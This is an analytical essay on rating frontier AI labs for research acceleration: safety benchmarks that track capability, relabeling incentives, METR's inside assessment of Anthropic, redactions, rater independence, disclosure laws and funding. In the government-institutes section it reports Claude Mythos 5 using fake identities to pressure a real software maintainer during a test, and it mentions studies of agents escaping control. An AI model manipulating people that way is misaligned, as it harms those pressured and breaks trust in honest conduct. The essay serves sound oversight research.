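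The choice of formula could matter as much as the subject being measured. A well-calibrated model, for example, is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Of two standard measures of calibration, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score also rewards correct answers, so a more knowledgeable model does better on it even if it is no better calibrated.

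Weaker models were less sycophantic and knew less about biological weapons, so a rater could give a company safety credit for having fallen behind.

These correlations describe benchmarks and can't show what a particular project did. A team could raise a model's ETHICS score without improving anything else. Researchers can check for this by testing a method on one fixed model, but Ren and colleagues warn that the norm of doing so has been weak and that people drop it once a benchmark becomes popular.

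### What later studies changed

The models in that study are now old, but the main finding has held up fairly well. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed 48 of the benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with each other. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behavior. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

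One example is BBQ, a bias benchmark. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

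Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently, so a project could count as safety progress on one test of bias and not on another. This disagreement isn't necessarily a flaw, since bias, for example, may have several unrelated parts.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and picks out the unsafe ones. Models' overall accuracy, with safe and unsafe records weighted equally, correlated at 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records they correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16, but that figure is unstable, since it was 0.85 when the study had covered just nine models. On the benchmark's official score, a program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models.

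Researchers can sometimes design a safety test so that a more capable model doesn't automatically score higher. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first pressured models to say something false, then asked them neutral questions to find out what they believed. They counted a statement as a lie only if it contradicted the model's own belief, so a model could be ignorant and still honest. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (87.3%) but negatively with honesty (−59.9%). A company probably couldn't earn credit on this test just by training a bigger model.

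### The incentive to relabel

When the site AI Lab Watch launched in 2024, it gave a company twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight as for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and co-authored the Safetywashing study, said this set a poor incentive because a company could easily describe capability work on the way to superintelligence as scalable oversight. He also pointed out that outsiders can assess red teaming, and that a company could get the oversight points without using the research in any model it released.

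A company could relabel capability research as safety research without lying. Suppose a team trains a model to answer questions about long documents. The company could call this a product improvement, or it could report the results on the QuALITY benchmark and call it oversight research. If a rater adds a point for each safety project and subtracts one for each capability project, the second label scores two points higher than the first. If the rater only adds points for safety, as the Future of Life Institute's count of safety publications does, the difference is one point. Penalizing capability research therefore doubles the reward for relabeling it.

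Even without a rating, reputation can affect which work gets labeled safety research. Ren and colleagues argue that people often accept work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. Hendrycks made a similar complaint about AI Lab Watch, which said that labs other than the leaders published basically no alignment research. Meta had published dozens of papers it called alignment, and he thought they didn't look very different from some of the work safety researchers admired. He considered that kind of work general capabilities research, whoever did it.

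### Deterring useful safety work

A rater who penalized every safety project with a capability side effect would make the opposite mistake. Christiano worries about an alignment community that avoids any problem whose solution would make AI more useful, and perhaps avoids engineering altogether. When it mattered, its members would have little practice at making things work. He compares slowing AI down this way to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters oppose new ones.

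Many ordinary safety problems are also product defects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten of them, including making claims that a source doesn't support and obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. Businesses want both fixed. If a rating penalized safety research for the side effect of improving products, a company would do better to study failures that no customer had noticed, or to fix the common ones without disclosing how.

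### Sorting by purpose or by effect

A rater could go by a project's stated purpose. This is easy and protects work like Christiano's, but labs could relabel capability work as safety research. Christiano doesn't think that improving RLHF automatically counts as alignment research. He wants an argument that the work addresses an important failure. A rater could ask for that argument before there are results, including what result would show that the project had failed. Similarly, Chen and colleagues required each of their agents to write a short paper explaining its method before training began, and a monitor rejected the method if the code did something materially different. Asking in advance would make it harder to claim a safety purpose after a capability project had succeeded, but a company could still write a good argument for a project it wanted anyway.

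Another option is to sort by **measured effect**, comparing how much a method improves safety with how much it improves capability. The same study shows how this might work. Each agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program tested the model for the targeted failure and for knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The program disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's abilities, but it didn't penalize methods that increased them, since the aim was to find fixes that people would use. A rater would need to add a penalty for capability gains.

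Reporting the reduction in failures and the capability gain side by side would be better than dividing one by the other, because a small error in measuring capability can greatly change the ratio. If a method reduces a failure by 40% and raises capability by 0.2 points, the ratio is 200. If the true capability gain is 0.1 points, which a test could easily confuse with 0.2, the ratio is 400. If there is no gain, the ratio is undefined. Neither approach would work for the weak-to-strong experiment, which has only one number for both effects.

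Measured effects also leave out what happens after the research. Christiano saw only modest differences between an OpenAI model that learned from highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. A rater comparing those two models might have classified RLHF as safety work with a small effect on capabilities. If Habryka is right, most of the acceleration came from the investment that followed, which no benchmark could have detected.

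Automated safety research could have a similar hidden effect. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures, so this doesn't mean the rest of the training was unnecessary. But a company that could do much of its alignment training in a few days might release its next model sooner.

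### Counting only what a company publishes

The AI Futures Project's pacing proposals would use a publication requirement to avoid most of the sorting of safety research from capability research. Frontier companies would have to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research, or donate it to outside safety nonprofits. The research would count only if the company published the results and the code. Auditors would mainly check that it had, and wouldn't have to decide whether each experiment was really about safety. The group credits Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, with inspiring the idea.

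The rule removes the advantage of cheating. Suppose a company spends $20 million on computing for a capability project, and the resulting method saves $30 million for any company that uses it. If the company keeps the method secret, it gains $10 million and its rivals gain nothing. If it has to publish, it still gains $10 million, but each rival that adopts the method gains $30 million without paying for the research, which leaves the company $20 million behind each of them. It would do better to run the project on the computing power it doesn't have to account for.

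This removes the competitive gain, but a company that could use the method on far more chips than its rivals might still profit from publishing it. When capability work slips through, publication also spreads it to everyone, which is Ellen's objection to the scaling-laws paper. The AI Futures Project would therefore start by requiring companies to devote at least about 5% of their computing to safety, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities, and raise the minimum to perhaps 25% once the system seemed to work. In its model of the later stage, companies openly devote 5% of their computing to capabilities, and the 25% for safety advances capabilities as much as another 5% would. This side effect would double the effective computing devoted to capabilities, though its size is an assumption and nobody has measured it.

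RLHF would have passed this test easily, because OpenAI published the main papers. A rating based on the test would have given the company credit for research that, according to Habryka, made powerful AI arrive a month or more sooner. The test discourages companies from disguising capability work as safety work, but it can't do much about research that advances both safety and capabilities.

The proposal could also make safety research less relevant. A company wouldn't want to run safety experiments with its best production code and algorithms if it then had to show them to competitors, so it might use older or simpler systems, where the results matter less. The proposal allows exceptions for code that would reveal a model's architecture, and researchers could ask the auditors for more. The auditors would see everything and make sure that any capability progress was made public. The group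 also considers letting the research stay private, with auditors confirming that it is about safety and estimating what the company would gain from any capability insights. That would protect the methods, but someone would again have to separate safety research from capability research.

The automated research shows how much an exception might cover. Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat the experiments on small open models, but not the one on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is the experiment closest to how a frontier company would use the method.

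## Who could produce a credible rating

Outsiders can watch a lab's launches and test its public models, but a rater scoring acceleration would also need information the lab keeps private. Getting that information requires a much closer relationship with the company than grading its published policies does.

A credible rater would need access to labs' internal data, because lab staff use models that the public hasn't seen. It would need to be independent of the companies it rates, in its staff's friendships and job prospects as well as its funding. It would need the freedom to publish conclusions a company dislikes, with enough evidence for other people to check them. It would also need to operate for several years, because nobody can tell whether a lab has sped up without comparable measurements over that time.

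Raters' need for access to models works against their independence. Companies mostly decide which outsiders see their models, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes former METR researcher Lawrence Chan on the result: "you have to stay on their good side."

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The closest thing so far to an inside rating of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees studied Anthropic's internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews with its staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

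Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and forecasts of a future model's performance. It also supplied the date when each model became available to most of its employees (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). With those dates, a rater could put internal and public models on one timeline, so a lab would gain much less by keeping its best model internal. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

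Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a program or another model can grade the result. METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not have surprised it.

The main evidence it could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. That range would mean Anthropic fitted between about five extra weeks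 and nearly two extra years of progress into the past year.

Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If a rater set the penalty in proportion to the speed-up above 1, using 1.4 instead of 1.9 would cut the penalty by more than half.

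METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then on the simplest reading the company would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring had probably mattered most, and the company's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

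Access to internal models made a difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. That argument is hard to maintain once the internal models are included. Mowshowitz also says that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so it is hard to accuse them of finding what they were looking for.

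But METR measured how fast one company was improving, not that company's effect on others. A lab could double its own pace and still trail the frontier, or keep a constant pace while its published methods sped up other labs. The assessment therefore supplies one part of an acceleration score, but doesn't estimate how fast the frontier would have advanced without the company.

The study also leaves out how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which a rater would badly want to know. METR had planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. No other lab has opened itself to a comparable study of its speed, so a grade based on this one would have penalized Anthropic for agreeing to be studied.

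### Why the best evidence stayed hidden

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. It listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

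Anthropic explained that this information "could accelerate other AI developers." That is quite plausible. Suppose the full report showed that AI agents had halved the work in one stage of training but had hardly helped with another. A rival would then know where to use its own agents without repeating Anthropic's experiments. Even from an estimate of how much Anthropic's methods had improved, competitors would learn how much improvement they had yet to find.

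Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, also said that the details were commercially sensitive, and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). An outsider cannot tell which lines the company removed to avoid speeding up the race and which it removed to protect its business, and removing a line would often do both.

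A rater who withheld such evidence to avoid helping rivals would be asking the public for a lot of trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks the science is too young for that kind of trust. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but Cotra argues that nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies don't make standardized claims an auditor could confirm or refute. She would rather companies published the evidence itself.

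Her argument is stronger for danger than for speed. METR's headline estimate, its range and much of its method survived the redactions, and a rating probably needs little more. "About twice the old pace, possibly 1.3 or 3 times" is enough to put a company in a broad band. But readers can't tell whether METR weighed the hidden evidence sensibly. A second assessor with the same access could check that without publishing anything sensitive. Mowshowitz goes further and supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

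Every extra assessor is also another place the secrets could leak from. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of its credit for running public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A rater holding the training secrets of several rival labs would be a much more attractive target.

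### What companies report about themselves

A rater without inside access would have to rely on companies' own accounts. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much those accounts can leave out. METR read both the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that it might plausibly exceed two overall. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

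The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" may have been accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it that the figure was 1.97. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

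METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's earlier report, from February, relied on a weak staff survey, and that one missing answer was counted as a "no" in its summary. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because METR had other evidence.

Companies can also choose which honest number to report. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, started from the eightfold figure and concluded that coding agents alone had at least doubled what a researcher could get done, though Kwa (2026) notes that colleagues disagree.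 METR's figure for the models themselves was about two. A lab could quote the 12 to impress investors or the two to avoid a bad grade.

Within two months, Google DeepMind gave quite different impressions of how much AI was speeding up its own progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company credited more computing power and organizational investment. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

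The two accounts may be compatible. AI's contribution could have grown during the autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using "recursive self-improvement" loosely to mean any help AI gives developers. He was also explaining why Gemini models were coming out faster, and crediting AI makes a lab sound advanced. But a rater who relied on the October statement would have given Google DeepMind little or no penalty for internal acceleration, while a rater who relied on the November interview might have given it a large penalty. The company itself had chosen and calculated the figures in the October statement.

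### The other candidates

| Rater | Access to internal data | Independence | Freedom to publish | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Deep at Anthropic, by invitation | No fees, but free model use and close social ties | Controls its conclusions, while companies can redact the evidence | Has evaluated models since 2023 |
| Future of Life Institute | Survey answers from five of nine companies | Campaigns on the issue it grades | Full | Four editions |
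| AI Lab Watch | None | One outsider's judgment | Full | Unmaintained since September 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Mostly public test results | Has taken money from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Full for public data | Runs a continuing index |
| Government institutes | Some models before release | No fees, but a stake in national success | Limited by secrecy and politics | Depends on the government of the day |

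METR looks strong on paper, and it has disclosed most of its weaknesses. One member of METR's Anthropic team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Some METR staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and METR has worked from a research center that also hosts people from the labs. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people they were auditing would have to step aside, and Gyges thinks a similar rule would probably disqualify METR.

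That standard may be too strict for a field with so few qualified people, but METR's account of an earlier project supports part of the criticism. In February and March 2026, METR studied the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave it access to their best internal models, and none had a right to approve the final report. But the companies could redact their own information or leave the project without a public announcement. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies affected its judgment. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies.

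A rating compares companies. METR could probably keep its access while publishing a separate assessment of each lab, but it might lose some of that access if it ranked them.

The Future of Life Institute has the opposite strengths. It ranks nine companies, decides for itself what to publish, and has kept its indicators largely the same between editions, so readers can follow a company over time. But it has no inside access beyond a survey, and it wants a ban on superintelligence. It also gives credit for endorsing its own open letter. Outside reviewers give the grades, which helps, although one of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. If the institute gave Anthropic an F for acceleration, the company could fairly object that the grader had already taken a side. The institute also has a tie that could bias it in Anthropic's favor, since its co-founder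 Jaan Tallinn led the company's first big funding round in 2021. Nobody has shown that either connection changed a grade.

AI Lab Watch was not running a campaign and had no access to labs that it risked losing. But it was more or less the work of one person, and nobody took over when Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it in September 2025. A lapse like that weakens a list of safety practices, but it would make a measure of pace useless. The measure would have missed the speed-up that METR found, which began the following month.

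Epoch AI would be the natural choice to supply the capability scores. It can already date and rank public models, and it has no position on whether labs should slow down. But its index has Google DeepMind funding, and OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch agreed not to disclose OpenAI's funding until the company announced its o3 model in December 2024. Critics were reasonably annoyed that OpenAI had secretly paid for a test and then advertised its score on it. Epoch could publish the measurements for a rating while a different organization decided what to penalize, so that Epoch had less reason to please the companies or fear them.

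Government institutes can offer companies legal protection for secrets, which nonprofits can't. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that it will publish embarrassing findings, including its account of how Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer during one of the institute's tests. But governments have a stake in which country leads in AI. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves on safety, and an American agency seems unlikely to publish a low grade for a company because it pushed America's frontier too far. Government priorities also change, and in 2025 the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names.

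### What the law makes companies disclose

Disclosure laws could reduce a rater's dependence on invitations. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and regularly send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Those summaries come closest to what a rater needs, but they aren't public.

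California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Jared Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer. A company could therefore advance the frontier with a model for which the law requires no transparency report.

SB 53 handles redactions fairly well. A company can remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as is safe, and keep the full version for five years. A rater could ask companies to do the same. The five-year rule would let someone check later whether a redaction had protected a real secret or hidden an awkward fact.

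New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is broadly similar. It gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models because its threshold for presuming systemic risk is 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers have to document the computing power used in training and give that documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Those that follow the code of practice also send the office a safety report on each of these models. Here too, most of the useful material goes to officials, who have to keep trade secrets confidential.

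None of these laws requires a company to publish how fast its internal models are improving or how much AI contributes to its research. In 2025 METR advised the US government to measure the automation of research inside leading developers. An official could collect those figures from every large lab and publish them in broad ranges after a delay of some months. Labs that cooperated would then no longer look worse than labs that stayed silent.

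### Who pays

Credit ratings show what can happen when the companies being graded pay the grader. Investors originally bought the ratings, but from the 1970s bond issuers paid for them, and an issuer that disliked a preliminary rating could go to another agency. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of that failure, but a more pessimistic agency would also have lost customers.

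METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for this work, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and free model use. That access is valuable because without it METR could say little that Epoch couldn't. METR itself warns that criticizing a company's redactions could affect its future access. Companies could also leave METR's four-company study quietly, much as bond issuers could drop a disappointing rating before anyone heard about it. All four stayed, but companies in a later study might not. A rater could easily address this by announcing the participants at the start and reporting any withdrawals.

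Donations bring a less obvious conflict of interest. The people most willing to fund AI safety organizations include early investors in Anthropic, and the company's founders have said they will give away 80% of their wealth, much of which is in Anthropic shares. If some of the money goes to organizations that rate AI labs, their budgets will depend on the share price of a company they grade. A rater could refuse such gifts, as the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) suggest it should, since they rule out holding equity in the evaluated company or depending on it financially. But an AI safety nonprofit would find it much harder to refuse money from everyone who became rich through Anthropic than to refuse money from Anthropic itself.

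Another way is to charge every large developer a levy and have a third party choose the assessor. After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to new securities, so that issuers couldn't shop around for a favorable rating. The final law replaced the board with a study. A similar board for AI would need legal force, because a lab unhappy with its assessor could otherwise stop paying.

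The amount of work looks manageable. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it twice a year at all nine companies in the AI Safety Index would take around ten people working full time, plus staff time at the companies. Finding ten people with the right expertise and no ties to the labs would be harder than paying them.

### Assessors inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some large banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. Sam Altman supported the idea. By October six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic kept the right to require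 some redactions.

Evaluators who stay would notice changes that an eleven-week visit misses. They could record when staff began using a new model, or see that a company had kept training after announcing a pause. But they would have less authority than bank supervisors, who have legal powers and don't need the bank's permission to stay. Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. People who share an office for months also tend to become friends, and a few evaluators will be offered jobs. Fixed terms would help, as would a ban on working for the company for a year or two afterwards.

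A panel of assessors would make any one friendship matter less. The AI Futures Project's plan for limiting risk would combine estimates from several organizations, using the same weights for every company. An acceleration rating could do the same, but only if companies didn't choose the panel. Suppose three assessors estimate that a lab is working at 1.3, 2 and 3 times its old pace, figures that METR would have found unsurprising for Anthropic. The median is 2. If the lab replaces the assessor who answered 3 with one who shares the lowest estimate, the median falls to 1.3, even though every assessor answered honestly.

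Anthropic currently picks its own evaluators. Besides METR, it works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it has been talking to several others.
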